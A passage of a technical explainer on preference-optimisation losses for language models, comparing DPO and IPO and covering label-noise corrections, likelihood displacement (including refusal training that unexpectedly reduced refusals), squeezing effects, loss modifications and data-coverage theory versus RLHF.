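Having only one label per comparison also makes mistakes hard to detect, and DPO treats a mistaken label as just as certain as a correct one. Two standard remedies assume that a fraction ε of labels are flipped. They look similar but have nearly opposite effects on the problem of certainty.

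Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, mixes in some of the loss for the reverse order:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(β·h) − ε · log σ(−β·h)

This is the loss that DPO would have if a fraction ε of raters had chosen the other answer. Its minimum is at a finite margin, log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the best margin is 2.2 and the best log-ratio gap is 2.2/β, so β again controls the gap. Smoothing thus repairs DPO's exact minimum in much the same way as IPO does, but it adds an extra parameter and a deliberate bias towards caution.

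*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) instead subtracts the reverse loss and rescales:

corrected loss = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(β·h) + ε · log σ(−β·h)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is the true flip rate, this equals the loss on clean labels on average. A correct label appears with probability 1 − ε and a flipped one with probability ε, and when one averages over the two, the terms for the wrong order cancel. The correction removes the bias that flipped labels cause, but it doesn't make the policy cautious. On a pair with a single label, the corrected loss has no minimum at all. At a margin of 5 the slope of ordinary DPO's loss has shrunk to −0.007, while the corrected loss with ε = 0.1 still has a slope of −0.13 and keeps widening the gap. The method relies on opposing labels elsewhere in the data to hold this in check. (The names are easy to confuse: *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025)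 prints the smoothing formula under the corrected method's name, rDPO.)

Experiments disagree on how much flipped labels hurt DPO and whether smoothing helps. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and tested on clean ones. Plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. Smoothing and the corrected loss both slowed the decline, but performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. The paper's own method, which limits the influence of conflicting and extreme updates, did best. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found a much gentler decline on a planning task. Plain DPO beat answers from PaLM 2-L, a Google model, 83% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 80% with 30% flipped. A form of smoothing that used an estimated preference probability for each pair did worse, at 73% and 71%, so smoothing can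 apparently hurt when most labels are right.

Both remedies apply one noise rate to the whole dataset, but only some pairs are mislabelled. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tries to identify those pairs during training. It uses the policy's current margin to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, then reinforces, reverses or neutralises the pair accordingly. Margins are unreliable early in training, so the method stays close to plain DPO during a warm-up period.

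*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests IPO for noisy data, such as crowdsourced or AI-judged preferences, and for training over several epochs (passes through the data). The loss partly supports this advice. If everyone prefers A but a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, IPO's best gap shrinks from 1/(2β) to (1 − 2ε)/(2β), a modest, predictable change. But the squared loss reacts strongly to individual errors. Suppose β = 1 and the policy already favours the right answer by a margin of 2 when it meets a flipped label. The slope of IPO's loss is then −5, compared with −0.88 for DPO. DPO's slope never goes below −1, while IPO's steepens linearly with the margin.

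### One target for slight and strong preferences

IPO's fixed target avoids infinite gaps, but when each pair has only one label, a chosen answer that is barely better gets the same target as one that corrects a dangerous error.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, argue that a bare preference also leaves the right response unclear. Both answers may be good, in which case a model should imitate both, or both may be bad, in which case it should imitate neither. Their remedy uses the rating gap, an estimate of how much better the chosen answer is, which many AI-judged datasets already contain. In their version of IPO, the target for the log-ratio gap becomes

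1/(2β) + (rating gap)/β₁

where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. With β and β₁ both at 0.1, two answers with equal ratings have a target of 5, and answers that differ by one point have a target of 15.

They derive two related versions of DPO. One shifts the margin inside the logistic loss by an amount proportional to the rating gap. On a single label, the minimum of this loss is still at infinity, because the shift changes only the starting point. The other adds a squared penalty that pulls the margin towards the rating gap, which creates a finite minimum. Both outperformed plain DPO and plain IPO on average across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The rating-based IPO did less well than the shifted-margin DPO, even though the latter keeps its minimum at infinity, so the ratings seem to have helped more than a bounded target did.

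Ratings contain errors too. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two answers' ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs, performance fell quickly with β₁ at 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ at 1/10. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* also replaces the uniform target with a separate target margin for each pair, which it adjusts during training.

### DPO against IPO on language models

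The original evidence for IPO comes only from toy problems with a handful of possible answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to future work, and others have since compared IPO with DPO on them.

The most careful comparison is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). It tested eight offline methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and on Mistral 7B, starting each method from the same fine-tuned model. The search covered six values of β and three or four learning rates for both DPO and IPO, and each method was compared at its best setting. A test at one shared β would have favoured whichever method that value suited.

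Tuned this way, the two methods performed almost identically. On summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4o judge preferred DPO's output to the reference summary 91.2% of the time and IPO's 91.4%, a difference of one summary out of 500. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts with a model as judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 19.0% with DPO and 19.1% with IPO, and the uncertainty on each figure was well over a point. IPO had the best length-corrected score of all eight methods for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval, another model-judged benchmark, but this lead was not consistent across models and tests.

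The best settings suggest why the results are so close:

| Model and task | Best β for DPO | Best β for IPO | IPO's target gap, 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3B, general instructions | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 8B, general instructions | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, general instructions | 0.005 | 0.001 | 500 |

A target gap of 500 means changing the odds between the two answers by a factor of e^500, whereas the toy examples used targets of 0.5 or 5. IPO's finite target therefore has little effect unless the gaps become very large. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, IPO's push on a pair is only 10% weaker at a gap of 50 than at the start of training, and DPO's is 7% weaker. Over that range, both losses widen every gap at a nearly constant rate, and the length of training limits how far the gaps widen more than either loss does.

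IPO can also need more tuning to work well. Viano and colleagues ran most methods with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. To get good results from IPO, they divided the log-ratios by answer length, raised β to 0.8 and cut the learning rate tenfold. Dividing by length makes sense because IPO's target is fixed, and a total gap of 5 is a large change for a ten-token answer but a small one for a thousand-token answer. It also changes the loss, so "IPO" may refer to different methods in different papers.

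Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for a single epoch, which leaves DPO little time to exploit labels that look certain. Their results therefore don't settle whether to use IPO when training for several epochs, where the theory predicts a larger difference between the two methods. Developers could instead stop DPO early, but they would need a way to decide when to stop or which run to keep. Mahadik found that the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark results.

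A finite target doesn't prevent over-optimisation in general either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third offline loss, and found consistent over-optimisation with all three. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. IPO's target also doesn't stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely during training.

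## Why can training make the preferred answer less likely?

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −55, and training moves them to −60 and −90. The chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. But its log-probability has dropped by only 10, while the rejected answer's has dropped by 35, so the log-ratio gap is 25. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08. At β = 0.02, IPO's target gap is 25, so its loss falls to zero.

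Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the preference loss falls. Displacement is benign if the lost probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as a rewording of the chosen answer, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Other groups had already reported the falling probabilities and blamed models that were too small, training pairs that interfered with one another, answers with many tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that removes most of these causes.

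### One prompt, one-word answers

Each prompt contains a statement, and the model says with a single token whether it agrees. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, Razin and colleagues trained each model with DPO on one randomly picked prompt. They repeated this for ten prompts, and the table gives the average of the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during each run.

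| Model | Training preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other spellings of "no" |
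| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other spellings of "sure" |

Llama's largest drop in the preferred answer's probability was benign. A language model has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a space in front, and the probability moved from one of these to the others, so the model still agreed with the statement. The catastrophic cases came from pairs of answers with similar meanings. Training OLMo and Gemma to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

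The chosen token also lost probability when Razin and colleagues skipped the supervised fine-tuning, and when they used IPO instead of DPO. Limited capacity can't explain the drop either, because an 8-billion-parameter model is more than large enough to learn one preference between two words.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals always ranked higher. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

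On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The common trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain these drops, because the training rewarded only refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. These pairs resemble "No over Never" because they teach the model to prefer one refusal to another, and the probability that the refusals lose can go to an answer that complies. When Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as they had on the full dataset.

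The models had written these answers themselves just before training, so the failure doesn't require old data or data from another model.

### How similar answers push the chosen one down

Training can make the preferred answer less likely because of how a language model computes token probabilities in its last step. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. The model takes the dot product of the hidden state and each output vector to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Every score depends on the same hidden state, so changing it can change all the scores at once.

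For a pair of single tokens, a DPO or IPO update moves the hidden state in the direction

(chosen token's output vector) − (rejected token's output vector)

If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common. The difference can point away from the chosen token and towards a third token. Output vectors tend to encode meaning, so the third token can have the opposite meaning.

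A small example shows this. Suppose there are only three tokens and the hidden state has two numbers:

| Token | Output vector | Probability | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Rejected | (1.5, −1) | 0.05 | −1.49 |
| Third | (−1, 1) | 0.15 | +1.76 |

The update direction is (1, 0) − (1.5, −1) = (−0.5, 1). A token gains probability if its output vector has a larger dot product with this direction than the average vector does. The probability-weighted average vector is (0.725, 0.1). The chosen token's vector differs from it by (0.275, −0.1), and the dot product of this difference with the update direction is 0.275 × (−0.5) + (−0.1) × 1 ≈ −0.24. The same calculation gives the other two rates. The rejected token falls faster than the chosen one, so the loss decreases, while the third token gains all the probability they lose.

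If training continues and only the hidden state changes, it keeps moving in the same direction. IPO would stop at its target gap, but the chosen token may have lost most of its probability by then. With β = 1 the target is 0.5, and the chosen token still has 69% of the probability when the gap reaches it. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the chosen token is down to 0.2% at that point. DPO has no target gap on a single pair, so the third token's probability would approach 100%.

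Real training also changes the output vectors, which adds an upward push on the chosen token equal to the squared length of the hidden state times (1 − chosen probability + rejected probability). Razin and colleagues prove a theorem that covers changes to both the hidden state and the output vectors. In the example, the hidden state must be about (2.96, 4.25) to produce the stated probabilities, so the extra push is about 6.7. This far outweighs the −0.24 from the hidden state, so the chosen token would rise if the hidden state and the output vectors trained at the same speed. Razin and colleagues also prove that with a frozen hidden state and one-token answers, the chosen token can never lose probability. Displacement therefore depends on how strongly training moves the hidden state. The theorem treats each hidden state as a free parameter, but a real network produces it with many shared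 layers, so only experiments can show which push is larger in practice.

Other training pairs can lower the chosen answer's probability further. The obvious case is when the same token is the chosen answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another. But a pair that doesn't include that token can also lower its probability, because the hidden states of different prompts tend to point in similar directions.

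### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer answers, the theorem adds terms that depend on how much the hidden states of the two answers overlap. Razin and colleagues simplified these terms into a score that a developer can compute before training. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen answer's tokens, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

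CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A high CHES score means that the chosen answer's overlap with the rejected answer is large relative to its overlap with itself. According to the theory, such pairs cause more displacement. The exact formula gives each overlap its own coefficient, but CHES sets them all to 1. Razin and colleagues justify this simplification by measuring the coefficients in real models and finding that most are positive.

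To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the fall. The same pattern held for IPO and on a second dataset.

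The raw score depends heavily on length because nearly all hidden states in these models point in broadly similar directions. If they were all identical with length 1, a 10-token chosen answer and a 20-token rejected answer would score 200 − 100 = 100, and swapping the two would give 200 − 400 = −200. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version that corrects for length. As expected, this version gave high scores to pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals.

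Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but keeping more than that lowered them again. Training on a different set of answers to the same benchmark, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, caused no displacement, so the prompts weren't the problem.

Filtering works here but discards most of the data, and later researchers have objected to that. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, argue that similar pairs still contain useful information and that the problem is how the usual loss handles them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. It then moves the model in a direction estimated from these yes-or-no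 results. Because each change must meet both conditions, one that lowers both probabilities counts as a failure, even if it widens the gap between them.

### Small edits and entangled gradients

An earlier explanation was based on how similar the two answers' text is. Pal and colleagues noticed in 2024 that chosen answers lost probability when the two answers in a pair differed by only a few tokens. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worked out what happens token by token when the answers differ by a single word in the middle.

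When two answers differ by one word, the tokens before that word have the same context in both, so the push up and the push down cancel. At the differing word, the chosen token becomes more likely. After it, the tokens are the same again but their contexts differ. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the chosen answer pushes the score up by 0.1 and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.3. If the contexts are similar enough for these pushes to combine, the token becomes less likely. A long shared ending contains many such drops, which can outweigh the gain at the differing word.

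Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both labels were followed by the word "sentiment", the correct answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when the added text was "sentiment based on my judgement".

These pairs are artificial, though, and Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was almost no help in predicting when the preferred answer becomes less likely on UltraFeedback. Two refusals can share few words and still have similar hidden states. Edit distance seems to matter only as a rough proxy for that similarity.

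Yuan and colleagues also describe a more general effect, which they call gradient entanglement: the change in each answer's log-probability depends on the other answer's gradient as well as its own. Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g_l for that of the rejected answer's. For a small DPO step,

change in chosen log-probability ∝ g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

change in rejected log-probability ∝ g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l

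The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities never shrinks, but the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever the overlap g_w · g_l is larger than g_w · g_w. In the three-token example, the overlap is 0.32, g_w · g_w is 0.09 and g_l · g_l is 1.81, so both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer had the much larger gradient, both could become more likely, which is also bad when the rejected answer is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient. When they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, the average log-probabilities of both answers fell under DPO and under a version of IPO that divides by answer length.

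This condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall is more general than the hidden-state theorem, because it comes from a first-order expansion of the changes in the two log-probabilities and so applies to any model. However, only the theorem explains where the overlap comes from. The expansion can also be inaccurate. In the GPT-2 tests with longer endings, the chosen answer's probability fell even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the approximation being too loose.

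### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked many variants of the chosen and rejected answers during DPO and found that none of them became more likely. Any probability these answers lost must have gone to other outputs.

Ren and Sutherland argue that pushing down an unlikely token mostly raises the probability of the token that is already most likely. In a four-token example, the top token has probability 0.90, the chosen token 0.05, an unrelated token 0.04 and the rejected token 0.01. Lowering the rejected token's log-probability by gradient descent raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the top token's score rises by 0.90 units and the chosen token's by only 0.05. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the top token's log-probability is up by 0.10 units, while the chosen token's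 is down by 0.75, the unrelated token's by 0.76 and the rejected token's by 1.79. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected answer is less likely to begin with and when more of the probability is already on the top token. They suggest that it may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

This calculation includes only the push against the rejected token. DPO also pushes the chosen token up, and in this example the two pushes together raise the chosen token by 0.96 and lower the favourite by 0.04. Razin and colleagues made the general objection that in the one-token model Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the hidden state is fixed, the upward push always cancels the squeezing of the chosen token. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain a fall in the chosen answer's probability in that model.

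Squeezing may still matter for longer answers. After the first word where the two answers differ, the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts and need not cancel, though Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated here. Squeezing also explains why answers that resemble neither member of the pair lose probability, which the hidden-state theorem does not explain.

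Later papers also explain the drop by squeezing, but they attribute the squeezing to different causes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where downward pushes make prediction errors grow fastest, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes it to rejected answers that the model can already reject easily. The loss on such a pair is small, but the downward push on the rejected answer can still be disproportionately large.

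### Changes to the loss

The simplest remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer:

DPO loss − λ · log π(y_w | x)

Razin and colleagues prove that this adds an upward push of λ · (g_w · g_w). In the three-token example with β = 0.1, λ must exceed about 0.14 to stop the chosen token's probability from falling at the start of training. In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised refusals by more. The term treats every chosen answer as a good demonstration, which doesn't suit pairs where the chosen answer is only the less bad of the two.

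DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, is more selective. Hu and colleagues describe it as a penalty designed to keep log-likelihoods high when the two answers differ by small edits. The penalty applies only if the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

−log σ(β·h − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x)))

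In the opening example, β·h is 2.5 and the chosen answer has lost 10 units of log-probability. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is 5, which raises the loss to 2.58, above its starting value of 0.69. The policy can no longer reduce its loss by making both answers less likely in this way. In the summarisation runs by Yuan and colleagues, DPO-Positive and other losses with an explicit term for the chosen answer consistently made it more likely. But making the chosen answer more likely doesn't ensure the best model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that its own method, MixDPO, did better than both DPO-Positive and DPO with a fine-tuning term on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. MixDPO keeps the difficult pairs but plans the order of training around difficulty.

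Another approach, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), weakens the push against the rejected answer by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1. Some pairs in UltraFeedback have practically no difference to learn, including one in which both answers are the single word "Female." In a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gradients of the two answers pointed partly in the same direction for 71% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set, so a smaller f should make the chosen answer more likely. A smaller f also narrows the margin, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping it close to 1. They report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

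A factor f close to 1 does little to counter strong displacement. In the three-token example, the chosen token's rate of change is 0.086 − 0.323·f, so the token rises only if f is below about 0.27. Lowering f from 1 to 0.95 only improves the rate from −0.24 to −0.22.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only where squeezing should be worst. They multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by

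g = σ(50 · (s − 0.1))

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. With s at 0.2 the factor is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At 0.1 the factor is one half, and as s approaches zero it drops below 1%. A second version looks at the answer's least likely tokens instead of the average.

Their experiments compare several remedies. The table shows changes in log-probability for a 410-million-parameter model trained on 5,000 of Anthropic's dialogue pairs. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, "extended fine-tuning", first trains the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely when DPO begins.

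| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.4 to −3.9 | 8.5 to 8.9 |

Neither extended fine-tuning nor DPO-Shift helped much here. IPO reduced the fall by more than 90%, and adding the gate to IPO turned the remaining fall into a small rise. Some of IPO's advantage may come from opening a smaller gap, but that isn't enough to prevent the fall. Extended fine-tuning ended with a gap about as small as IPO's, and the chosen answers still lost 12 units. The gate also reduced squeezing in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but its effect depends on the threshold. In one run that combined the gate with extended fine-tuning, a lower threshold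 meant that the gate barely switched on, and the chosen answers lost 5.4 units.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty from which the DPO loss is derived. This penalty is the sum over answers of π_ref · f(t), where t is the ratio π/π_ref and f(t) = t · log t. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. Because t · log t is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, this restricted penalty falls as the probability of each answer in the dataset drops towards 37% of its reference value. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under the restricted objective gives every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its reference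 probability.

This suggests using a function with its lowest point at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues choose f(t) = ½(log t)², which is lowest at exactly 1, and derive a loss they call SquaredPO:

−log σ(β · [log(t_w)/t_w − log(t_l)/t_l])

Here t_w and t_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected answers. Unlike in DPO, each log-ratio has its own β, which grows as that answer's probability falls. If the chosen answer drops to half its reference probability, its β doubles, and so does the penalty for a given log-ratio.

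They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the untrained model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen answers still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. The two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks after one epoch.

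SquaredPO's win rate of 51% in this test is barely better than no training, so it prevented harm more than it improved the model. It also doesn't rule out displacement. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but did not establish whether it is sufficient. For example, suppose that at β = 0.01, the value they used, the chosen answer loses 5 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 6. The expression inside σ is then about 17, so SquaredPO's loss is practically zero even though both answers have become much less likely. DPO's loss would still be 0.69, and training would continue to change the model. Part of SquaredPO's stability may therefore come from stopping early. The experiment used one β, tuned for neither method, so it doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β or fewer steps would have done as well.

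### When the fall does no harm

A small fall in the chosen answers' probability is sometimes unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument from a 2024 follow-up by some of DPO's inventors. Over answers sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers until it reproduces their distribution, those answers are in effect samples from it, so any change to the policy must lower their average log-probability. The argument doesn't limit the size of the fall, and it doesn't cover every case, since a reference model seldom matches the chosen answers exactly. It is therefore consistent with both the small rises under gating and the larger falls that Razin and colleagues found without any fine-tuning.

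A fall in the preferred answer's probability can even be desirable. That answer may come from a weaker model or be the better of two poor ones, in which case a good policy should shift probability to something better. DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models despite such falls, which led Razin and colleagues to suggest that displacement is often benign in that setting. A request for advice, for example, has many acceptable answers, so when one becomes less likely, another can easily become more likely.

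The risk is greater when acceptable answers are rare or when the chosen answer is exactly what the developer wants, such as a worked proof or an answer copied from a stronger model. Several groups found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and Razin and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic displacement. Most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong, so when the correct solution loses probability, almost all of it goes to wrong answers.

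## What happens to answers the data never covered?

When training makes both answers in a pair less likely, the probability they lose must go to other answers. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the probability ratios between compared answers, so an answer that appears in no pair can end up with almost any probability without affecting either loss.

### Many policies with the same loss

An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows this with three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model makes all three equally likely, but the data compare only A and B. If every rater prefers A and β is 1, IPO's only requirement is that A be e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as B. All of these policies meet it:

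| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

Each is one of infinitely many global minima of the loss. The best policy under IPO's original objective depends on how often C would beat A and B. That policy gives C 23% of the probability if C always loses and 44% if C always wins, but the data contain no comparisons of C with A or B.

DPO's loss also doesn't determine how much total probability the two compared answers get. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and β is 1, the loss is lowest when A is four times as likely as B, whether the two together have all of the probability or 1% of it.

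The minimum a training run reaches depends on the model and the optimiser. If each answer had its own adjustable score, a gradient step would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. IPO would then finish with C's probability at 0.326, slightly below where it began. In a language model, answers share parameters, so a step that changes the scores of A and B also changes C's, and nothing in the loss corrects that change.

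### What RLHF's penalty would notice

RLHF averages its KL penalty over the policy's own answers. A policy that gives C a probability of 99% generates C almost every time, so the penalty would reflect C's probability.

Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Two policies both have the right ratio between A and B, but one leaves C at 0.1% and the other raises it to 99%. IPO's loss is the same for both. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.03 and 6.8, so RLHF's penalty is more than 200 times larger for the second.

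The penalty limits this movement but doesn't rule it out. The reward model's training data doesn't include C either, and if the model overrates C by enough, RLHF will also move the policy towards it.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme counterexample to the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent. There are three possible answers, and the reference model never produces the third. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 still minimises DPO's loss, because the second answer, which was the rejected one, has a probability of zero. PPO gives probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, since any probability on the third answer would make the KL penalty infinite.

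In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that this example needs both certain preferences, which imply an infinite reward gap, and arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. They construct a counterexample that needs neither condition.

In their example, the reference model again produces only A and B. DPO learns rewards for both that are 0.01 too low. The difference between the two rewards is correct, so DPO's loss is at its minimum. But at β = 0.1, this error multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

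Song and colleagues prove the general version. Let J(π) be RLHF's penalised objective with the true reward, and suppose that the learned reward is accurate on the reference model's answers:

E[(learned reward − true reward)²] ≤ ε, averaged over answers from π_ref

If the reference model leaves some answers uncovered, some policy satisfies this condition and has J(π) = −∞. A similar result holds for IPO, even when the policy minimises IPO's loss exactly.

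A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If C had a reference probability of 10^(−100), raising it to 9.5% would add about 22 to the KL divergence. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and training may never reach it.

### How much coverage each method needs

Coverage is how well the answers in the data represent those the trained policy might give. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the data, so they measure coverage by how much more likely an answer can be under a policy than under the reference model.

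Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π in the class and for every prompt and answer,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

Local coverage requires this only of policies near the reference model. For a given KL budget k, there is a constant C_k such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_k for every policy with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ k

If global coverage holds and the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's answers, DPO's policy falls short of the best policy π* by at most

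J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ constant · C_glo · √ε

For RLHF with the same reward error, local coverage is enough, provided the reward model's scores stay between −R and R:

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ constant · C_k · √ε, with k = 2R/β

The KL divergence between RLHF's policy and the reference model is at most 2R/β, because the policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which has zero penalty. Moving away from the reference model can increase the reward by at most 2R, so β times the KL divergence can't exceed 2R.

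DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no natural bound on answers outside the data. RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model could output unbounded scores, so RLHF's advantage over DPO depends on bounded scores as well as on sampling from the policy.

These guarantees are weak in absolute terms. If the class includes a policy that always gives one particular answer, C_glo must be at least one divided by that answer's reference probability. This minimum is in the tens of thousands for a fairly predictable hundred-token answer and far higher for unusual text. C_k is never larger than C_glo, but Song and colleagues point out that it can still grow exponentially with the KL budget. The theorems compare worst cases, so they don't establish that RLHF will beat DPO on a given dataset. Full coverage doesn't prevent every failure either, because a model that can't express the true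 reward may still rank answers wrongly.

### When moving beyond the data helps

Moving probability to an unseen answer can be useful. Song and colleagues describe each answer by two features and assume that reward is a weighted sum of them. Answer A has features (1, 0), B has (½, ½) and C has (0, 1), so B is halfway between A and C.

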